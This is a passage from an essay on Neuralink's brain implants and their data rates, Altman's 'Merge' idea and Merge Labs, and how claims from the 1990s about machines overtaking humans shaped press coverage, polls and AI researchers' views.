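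The surgeons usually target the area of cortex that controls a hand. When a paralysed person tries to move the hand, neurons in this area still fire, each faster for some intended movements than for others. The software first records this activity while the person imagines following a target on a screen, and learns which patterns go with which directions. It can then turn new patterns into cursor movements. It decodes the attempt to move, but not the person's reasons for moving or their other thoughts.

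Each implant has 1,024 electrodes, but only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's were working when Musk spoke to Fridman. About 400 of the second recipient's electrodes were giving signals, or 39 per cent according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh could still play chess and video games, browse the web and send texts, which he had previously done with a stick held in his mouth or not at all.

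### The people who have one

Reuters reported 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. In November the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, cleared the company to start a trial called LINK. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink put the number of participants to date at "30+" and called LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company relies on when it asks to sell a device. People with ALS, the most common form of the motor neurone disease that Hawking had, may be eligible. Neuralink did not announce how many people it would enrol or how long the trial would last.

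All of the company's trials aim to restore abilities. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two that are under way, one in which people with quadriplegia control computers and robotic arms, and one for people who have lost their speech. A third, for people with severe vision loss, is planned. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that, in the speech trial, the implant has already turned a patient's imagined words into audible ones in the voice they had before they fell ill.

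In 2017 Musk told Urban that people with no disability might be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take 50 years. By 2024 Musk was saying that thousands of people should have used the implant for years, at minimal risk, before the company considered offering it to healthy customers. Just over 30 people had received the implant by late 2026, so the company cannot meet that condition by 2027.

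Neuralink is also well behind the plan it showed investors. The plan called for 117 implants by the end of 2026 (11 in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 79 in 2026), but Neuralink had done about a quarter of them by November 2026, according to *Neuralink statistics* from the fan-run tracker ElonX.

### Ten bits a second

Neuralink measures the speed of its link with a game called Webgrid, in which the player clicks the square that lights up on a grid and mistakes lower the score. Choosing one of *N* equally likely squares conveys log₂ *N* bits. On a grid of 1,024 squares, a player who clicks one correct square every second and makes no mistakes therefore sends 10 bits a second.

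By January 2026 the best rate on ElonX's list was 10.39 bits a second, achieved by Nick Wray, who has ALS and also used the implant to feed himself with a robotic arm. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* says that able-bodied people typically manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. *Neuralink May 2026 Update*, a summary of a fan video, mentions another participant who had passed 10.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects several published estimates of human information rates, including some from a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister.

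| Channel | Bits per second | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| All human behaviour, typical rate | about 10 | *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* |
| Mouse, able-bodied user | 8 to 10 | Tesla North |
| Neuralink, best participant | 10.39 | ElonX |
| Reading | 28 to 45 | *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* |
| Speech, average over 17 languages | about 39 | *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* |
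| Musk's 2024 hope for 2029 | 1,000,000 | Fridman |
| All the senses together | about 1,000,000,000 | *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* |

The comparison is rough, because researchers count the bits in a cursor movement and in a sentence differently. The implant lets paralysed people control a cursor about as fast as someone using a mouse. This is a great medical achievement, but it conveys information at only about a quarter of the rate of ordinary speech. The speech trial may well raise the rate further, and if it succeeded completely, its participants could talk as fast as everyone else.

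The rate also hasn't grown at the pace of computers. Arbaugh, the first recipient, has a personal best of 9.51 bits a second, and the best result from the first two years of implants is only 9 per cent higher. Webgrid scores may understate progress, because the player has to notice each new square before choosing it, and a better implant doesn't shorten that delay. Musk told Fridman that the rate might reach a million bits a second within five years. Starting from 10 bits a second, that would take almost 17 doublings. If the record is still near 10 at the end of 2026, it would have to double about every two months to get there by August 2029.

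### What a faster link would add

A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so a move conveys about 5 bits, which a link of 10 bits a second sends in half a second. If the player thinks for three minutes first, an infinitely fast link from Neuralink would shorten the turn by less than 0.3 per cent and would not improve the move.

Zheng and Meister's survey suggests that much of life is like this. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they asked how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not change what a typist writes, so neither counts. By this measure, typing, movement, perception and memory all run at about 10 bits a second, although they use very different senses and muscles. If the limit is how fast people decide, more electrodes will not raise it. Reading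 suggests a similar limit on taking in information. The eye can take in far more than 45 bits a second, but people understand less when they try to read faster than that.

The figure of 10 bits a second is contested. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that all the estimates come from people acting through a natural body. Nobody has measured what a brain could do through a channel that bypasses the muscles. Such a channel might save a lot of labour for a composer who hears a whole orchestra in their head, or a designer who can picture a machine but has to draw it line by line, although it would not give them better ideas.

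Faster hardware by itself doesn't answer the question either. Neuralink's rival Paradromics claims in *Think Fast* that its device carries over 200 bits a second, some 20 times Neuralink's first reported results. Its engineers got the figure by playing sounds to sheep and working out from the animals' brain signals which sounds they had heard. The sheep weren't trying to communicate anything, so the figure measures only how much the device can carry.

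Musk acknowledged part of the difficulty. He told Fridman that having to squeeze an idea into a few words may force people to work out what matters most, and that with a higher data rate they would probably become more verbose. When Urban objected that even a person with an implant would think far more slowly than a computer, Musk conceded that bandwidth would not solve everything but called it "directionally correct". He also told Fridman that an AI might communicate at terabits, or trillions of bits, a second, in which case a person with a megabit link would still be a million times slower.

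### The Merge and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015 and now runs it, gave his own version of the argument in a December 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He thought people could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed, or merge with the machines. He preferred merging because he expected humans and AI to fight for dominance if they stayed separate. He also thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were shaping what people did and felt.

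Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, answered the same day that this "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Musk's version has the same weak point. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects to the goal itself, arguing that the human species would disappear even in Altman's good outcome. Altman would presumably reply, as Kurzweil does, that the people survive in a new form. The dispute would then be about identity, as it is with uploading.

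Altman has since helped to found Merge Labs, a company meant to bring the merge about. In August 2025, before the company had fully launched, the Financial Times reported that it was valued at $850 million, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was leading an investment in the company, which hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a blog post, calls Altman a master of selling a prospectus disguised as a prophecy. His financial interest does not show that he is wrong, but OpenAI now has a stake in both the machines people are supposed to fear falling behind and the remedy. So does Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models.

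Some of OpenAI's staff find the idea attractive. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains a move in July to Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years most people will talk to AI by thinking, and that it will be "a natural, joyful extension of you" instead of a coworker they struggle to keep up with. Earlier promises of this kind are a reason for caution. In 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It*, Facebook promised a cap that would transmit 100 words a minute from the brain within two years; it gave up the project in 2021.

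In Bashkansky's picture of a working day in 2027, the user is making coffee and briefly recalls what they want to say at lunch the next day. The headband passes this thought to the AI, which decides that an update to one of the user's graphs would be useful and has it made. This may be pleasant and productive, but the machine makes more of the decisions when the person has to spell out less.

### Speed and access

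Musk told Urban that nobody should develop superintelligence "too far" before a merged brain-computer interface was possible. In the 2024 conversation about implants, he also said that xAI had to increase its computing power for training faster than everyone else or its AI would be worse. By late 2026, AI models were completing programming jobs that take skilled people a day or more, while the best implants matched a computer mouse, so the interface is late by the standard Musk gave Urban.

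The technology would also have to reach nearly everyone. Musk argued that a world where everyone came from Superman's home planet would be safe, but a world with a single Superman who had Hitler's personality would not. He imagined billions of people joined to AI and deciding the future together. But some people would get the technology first, so for a time there would be only a few Supermen, the situation he most wanted to avoid. They would be the sinister elite Vinge described, and the danger would depend on how long that period lasted.

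The need for surgery would slow adoption. Musk told Fridman that he expected hundreds of millions of people to have a Neuralink within a couple of decades. Even 200 million in twenty years would require more than 27,000 brain operations a day, and in 2026 the company was doing about one a month. Urban hoped that a large number of connected people would keep one another in check, but people who could not afford the operation, or did not want it, would have no part in that.

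An interface that needed no surgery could spread much faster. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that in September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Kurzweil had recommended a similar approach in his reply to Hawking in 2001. Even if the particles worked, human decisions would still be slow.

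### Enhancing the people who make AI safe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a different use for enhancement. Enhanced researchers would solve alignment, the problem of giving machines the right aims, during an international halt in AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could reliably tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound and, like Bostrom, they worry there will be no second chance.

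This plan avoids the two worst problems of Musk's. A few hundred enhanced researchers might be enough, so nobody would have to operate on billions of people. The researchers also would not have to keep pace with the machines, because the halt would stop the machines from improving. A modest, one-off gain in ability could then be worth having, even though in a race it would delay the machines' overtaking people by only a few years. But the plan needs better judgement, which Neuralink's implants do not provide, and selecting embryos takes a generation to produce results, so the plan depends on a halt that lasts that long.

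*Humanity's Next Leap*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a halt to AI development is unlikely because effective limits would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will "roll the dice" instead, and concludes that they will need an accelerated fusion of people and machines to keep their "collective grasp on the world". Without a halt, enhancement has to be fast as well as effective, and nothing Neuralink has done so far is either.

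Intelligence also does not guarantee good intentions. Someone who worked out how to control a superintelligence could use it for themselves, and if only an enhanced mind could understand the solution, everyone else would have to take that person's word that it was safe. Yudkowsky had warned den Otter in 1999 that an upgraded human might go insane. The changes he and Soares have in mind are much smaller than those he discussed then, and ordinary people would have some defences. They could choose the candidates carefully, enhance people from rival countries and have them check one another's work, and insist wherever possible on proofs that a computer can verify. Such a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people would still have to judge whether the specification was what they wanted.

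## How far these claims changed views of AI as a threat

Musk could have arrived at his argument without Warwick. Similarly, the few writers who called AI dangerous in the 1990s may not have persuaded any of the many people who think so now. Better evidence of influence would be a person's own account of what changed their mind, or a shift in opinion that followed the claims and has no other good explanation. There is very little such evidence about newspaper readers, but several AI researchers and scholars of culture have named the books or people that influenced them.

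### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, study press coverage over the longest period. They collected more than three million New York Times articles published since January 1986 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and optimism about AI's future, then marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed.

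One of the fears was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The list also had separate entries for good and bad versions of the Singularity and of merging with AI. Examples of good merging were robotic limbs for disabled people and favourable discussion of transhumanism, and an example of bad merging was cyborg soldiers.

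Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if at least one worker ticked it. When they checked this rule on concern about military uses of AI, about 81 per cent of the ticked paragraphs did express that concern. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases.

Fast and Horvitz found the fewest AI articles in 1995 and a steep rise only from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control eventually more than tripled from its 1980s level, but Fast and Horvitz describe this growth as recent. They report no surge between 1997 and 2001, when Warwick, Kurzweil, Joy and Hawking were all in the news.

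The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect. The workers found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, and the yearly count was probably lower in the late 1990s because most AI coverage came later. One or two stories about Joy's essay could have noticeably raised the figure for 2000.

Favourable views of merging with AI also became more common, but medical progress may explain the whole increase. The count includes both articles about artificial arms and articles about keeping up with machines, without separating them, and "prostheses" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles from 2010 to 2015.

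For 2000 to 2004, the associated keywords included nanotechnology, longevity and DNA, all favourite subjects of transhumanists. Joy's essay may have helped connect these subjects with AI in journalists' minds. However, in 2000 President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology programme and scientists completed a draft of the human genome, so newspapers had other reasons to write about these subjects.

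In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) added The Washington Post and extended the period to 2020. They read 1,039 articles on AI and automation and also found more optimism than pessimism. They called one of the gloomier portrayals "Kasparov syndrome", the fear that machines are about to overrule people. In another, "Frankenstein monster", people have already lost control. Both include machines that take people's jobs, so even an exact count of both portrayals would not show how often the newspapers discussed machine rule.

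### The British press

Warwick had his largest audience in Britain. In 1999 Salon described him as the futurist most likely to appear in British newspapers predicting that computers might conquer the world. The newspapers did not necessarily believe him. The Guardian called his first implant "a stunt in cybernetics", and the Glasgow Herald called him a "publicity-hungry scientist".

Nobody seems to have counted British articles from the 1990s year by year, as Fast and Horvitz did for The New York Times. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a study of AI in British news, identifies the choice of sources as one way news outlets shape expectations. Since Warwick was such a frequent source, he plausibly influenced readers, but this does not show how many believed him.

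Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (2008), in *IBM's Chess Players*, examined British and American reports of Kasparov's matches against Deep Blue and found mainly "a language of anxiety rather than celebration". Writers in The Guardian and The Observer compared the computer to a monster. In 1994, after a cheap program beat Kasparov at fast chess, The Times asked what sets people apart from other mammals if not brainpower. Warwick's *March of the Machines* came out three years later, so it cannot have started this worry. Before the 1997 match, Kasparov told USA Today that brain superiority "keeps us in charge of the planet", which is the enhancement argument's premise about power.

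Bloomfield and Vurdubakis interpreted selected articles rather than counting them, so their finding is compatible with the generally optimistic coverage in The New York Times. American television was anxious too. In clips collected in Retro Report's *Are Robots Really Taking Over*, CBS calls the result "a blow against humanity", and ABC says it seemed to raise "all those old fears of superhuman machines", evidently expecting its viewers to know these fears already.

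### What pollsters asked

Pollsters in these years took little interest in machine takeover. According to GovAI's *Trend across time*, the US National Science Foundation ran eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 that asked whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated.

Other polls asked what people thought of computers in general. Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) asked Americans whether various inventions had been changes for the better or worse. The interviews took place in April and May, a few months after Kurzweil's and Moravec's books came out and while *The Matrix* was in cinemas. In Britain, *Science and the Public* (2000), by the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust, asked people how beneficial they found eleven areas of science and technology.

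| Country and year | Subject | Better or beneficial | Worse or not beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999 | Invention of the computer | 87% | 8% |
| United States, 1999 | The internet | 69% | 18% |
| United States, 1999 | Cloning of sheep | 15% | 49% |
| Britain, 2000 | Computing and the internet | 73% | 11% |
| Britain, 2000 | Cloning | 18% | 60% |

In both countries people disliked cloning and liked computers, but someone who likes today's computers may still fear what machines will do in thirty years. In the British survey, 36 per cent agreed that science was out of control and that nothing could stop it. Some of them may have had intelligent machines in mind, but the eleven areas included neither robots nor AI. Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* reports that Americans expected natural disasters, environmental calamities and terrorism in the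 new century, yet 81 per cent were optimistic about their own and their families' future.

Pollsters later asked people directly whether they saw AI as a threat. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36 per cent of the British public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Gallup has found Americans split over whether AI is a routine step in technology or a unique threat. Without a comparable figure from the 1990s, nobody can say how much the fear has grown since then, or how much of the growth is due to Warwick or Kurzweil.

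### Films, the millennium bug and older stories

*The Terminator* came out in 1984 and its first sequel in 1991, and both reached far more people than any book by Moravec or Warwick. Fast and Horvitz found that The New York Times associated AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, before most of the claims in question. The films made the idea of rebellious machines familiar, but it is less clear whether they made people believe it, since someone can enjoy a film about killer robots without thinking it could happen.

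Journalists also used the films to explain the scientists' warnings. Salon introduced Warwick by describing the plot of *The Matrix*, and the New Zealand Herald compared Hawking's forecast to the *Terminator* films. The warnings may have made the films seem less fanciful, while the films helped readers picture what the scientists meant. If so, neither can be singled out as the cause of the fear.

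The year 2000 computer bug made people fear that computers would fail, whereas Warwick feared that they would work too well. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Otto describes how *Wired* warned of blackouts on its cover in April 1999, announced in January 2000 that the future was fun again, and put Warwick on the next cover. The bug probably taught people how much they depended on computers, and Warwick had argued that this dependence would make machines impossible to switch off. The Pew figures suggest that the approaching deadline did not turn Americans against computers.

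Stories of creations that turn on their makers are much older. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818. In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he called for a war to destroy the machines. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill almost everyone. These stories help explain why readers understood Warwick at once, but they cannot explain why the fear grew after 2009, because they had existed long before then.

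Fast and Horvitz suggest two reasons for the general increase in AI coverage after 2009. Neural networks had begun to succeed at perception and language, and a front-page story had reported on a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California.

### AI researchers

Horvitz had convened the Asilomar panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to discuss the long-term future of the field. Most members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, the Singularity and a large-scale loss of control, much as the British society's committee had been in 2000, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The claims of Good and Vinge had therefore influenced what leading researchers discussed by 2009, but most of them were not persuaded.

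Some people had already changed their minds. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has said that he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001 and accepted its forecast that computing power would keep growing exponentially. In 2011 he named AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century. His account is unusually clear evidence that one of the books influenced someone important in AI. However, Kurzweil had promised that humans would merge happily with machines, so much of Legg's worry probably came from elsewhere.

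In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent most of his career warning against what these companies were trying to build. People who took the forecast seriously could conclude that they should prevent such machines from being built, make them safe, or build them first.

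In 2014 Hawking published a newspaper article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warning readers not to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. They began with *Transcendence*, a new film about an uploaded scientist, and cited Good's argument about self-improving machines and Vinge's term for the result, the "singularity". Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so the warning could no longer be attributed only to outsiders to the field.

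Progress in AI itself probably persuaded more researchers than any of these writers did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The large surveys of researchers measure how likely they consider a catastrophe, not where they got the idea, so they cannot show how many came to their views as Hinton did and how many as Legg did.

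### Religion and the missing body

Scholars of culture who read the books closely mostly studied what the forecasts showed about the people making them. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books on robotics and AI with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In the religious texts, believers live in a corrupt world, expect God to replace it soon, and hope for new and purified bodies in the next one. Geraci saw a similar pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, with evolution in place of God and uploading in place of resurrection. He also argued that such promises bring robotics prestige and money.

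The parallel with religion is much closer for Moravec and Kurzweil than for Warwick, who promised only a reprieve. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology objects that treating transhumanism as an extension of Christianity overlooks what is new in it. A simpler objection is that a forecast can resemble a religious story and still come true.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes at the start of *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that the book grew out of reading *Mind Children*, because Moravec's dream of uploading struck her as a nightmare. She traced how scientists in the history of cybernetics had come to think of information as separate from the material that carries it. She argued that information always needs a physical form, and that human thought depends on the thinker's particular body. According to the encyclopedia, she and others accuse believers in uploading of reviving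 Descartes's division between mind and matter while claiming to be materialists.

The philosopher David Roden replied that even if a human mind cannot move into silicon, other powerful and unpredictable minds might still develop there. Hayles's objection is therefore a reason to doubt uploading as an escape but, like Searle's, no reason to fear the machines less.

According to the encyclopedia, most scholarship on transhumanism deals with altering the human body or with religion. Many of these scholars saw the transhumanists themselves as the danger. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, for example, counted transhumanism among the greatest threats to humanity. The claims of the 1990s influenced these scholars mainly by giving them something to criticise.

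### From boundless growth to existential threat

In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), the political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces how transhumanists went from imagining a future of limitless growth to worrying about humanity's survival. The contrast between the Extropian Principles and the 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration supports her account.

The change also affected the movement's politics, because protecting humanity from extinction takes institutions, experts and probably governments, and the early Extropians saw little value in these. Taillandier's account is good evidence of how a small movement changed its views, and it fits how Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to study AI risk. It doesn't show how far the new fear spread beyond the movement.

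### Eugenics and the AI companies

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, argue that seven movements descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost anything a person can. They also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined purpose, and should build systems for particular tasks instead.

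Historical records support several of the links. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He also sent a racist email to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for it in 2023. The movement also has a financial link to the companies, since the investor Peter Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind.

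The last step in the argument, which links these people and payments to the motives of today's AI companies, is mostly assertion. A company can want a machine that does everything because it would make a great deal of money. The early eugenicists also relied heavily on state coercion, such as forced sterilisation, which the Extropians' libertarian principles ruled out. Gebru and Torres answer that later eugenics works through individual choice and that the old prejudices have survived the change. That may be true of particular people, but showing that such prejudices determine what the companies build would require evidence from inside those companies.

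James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to earlier versions of the argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored the left-wing futurist tradition, to which Hughes belongs. Their best point is that the label groups together people who disagree about the main question. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on building superintelligence, and Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with it. Shared origins can explain why they discuss the same future, but not why they disagree about whether it is desirable.

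Two books from 2025 extend this history to the AI companies. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker traces the ideas of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky to the billionaires who adopted them, and argues that the promised future is neither likely nor desirable. *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, gives more weight to ambition, rivalry and the need for capital. Both kinds of motive appear in an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, which became public in a lawsuit. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, a point Vinge had made in 1993. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, but he didn't propose human enhancement.
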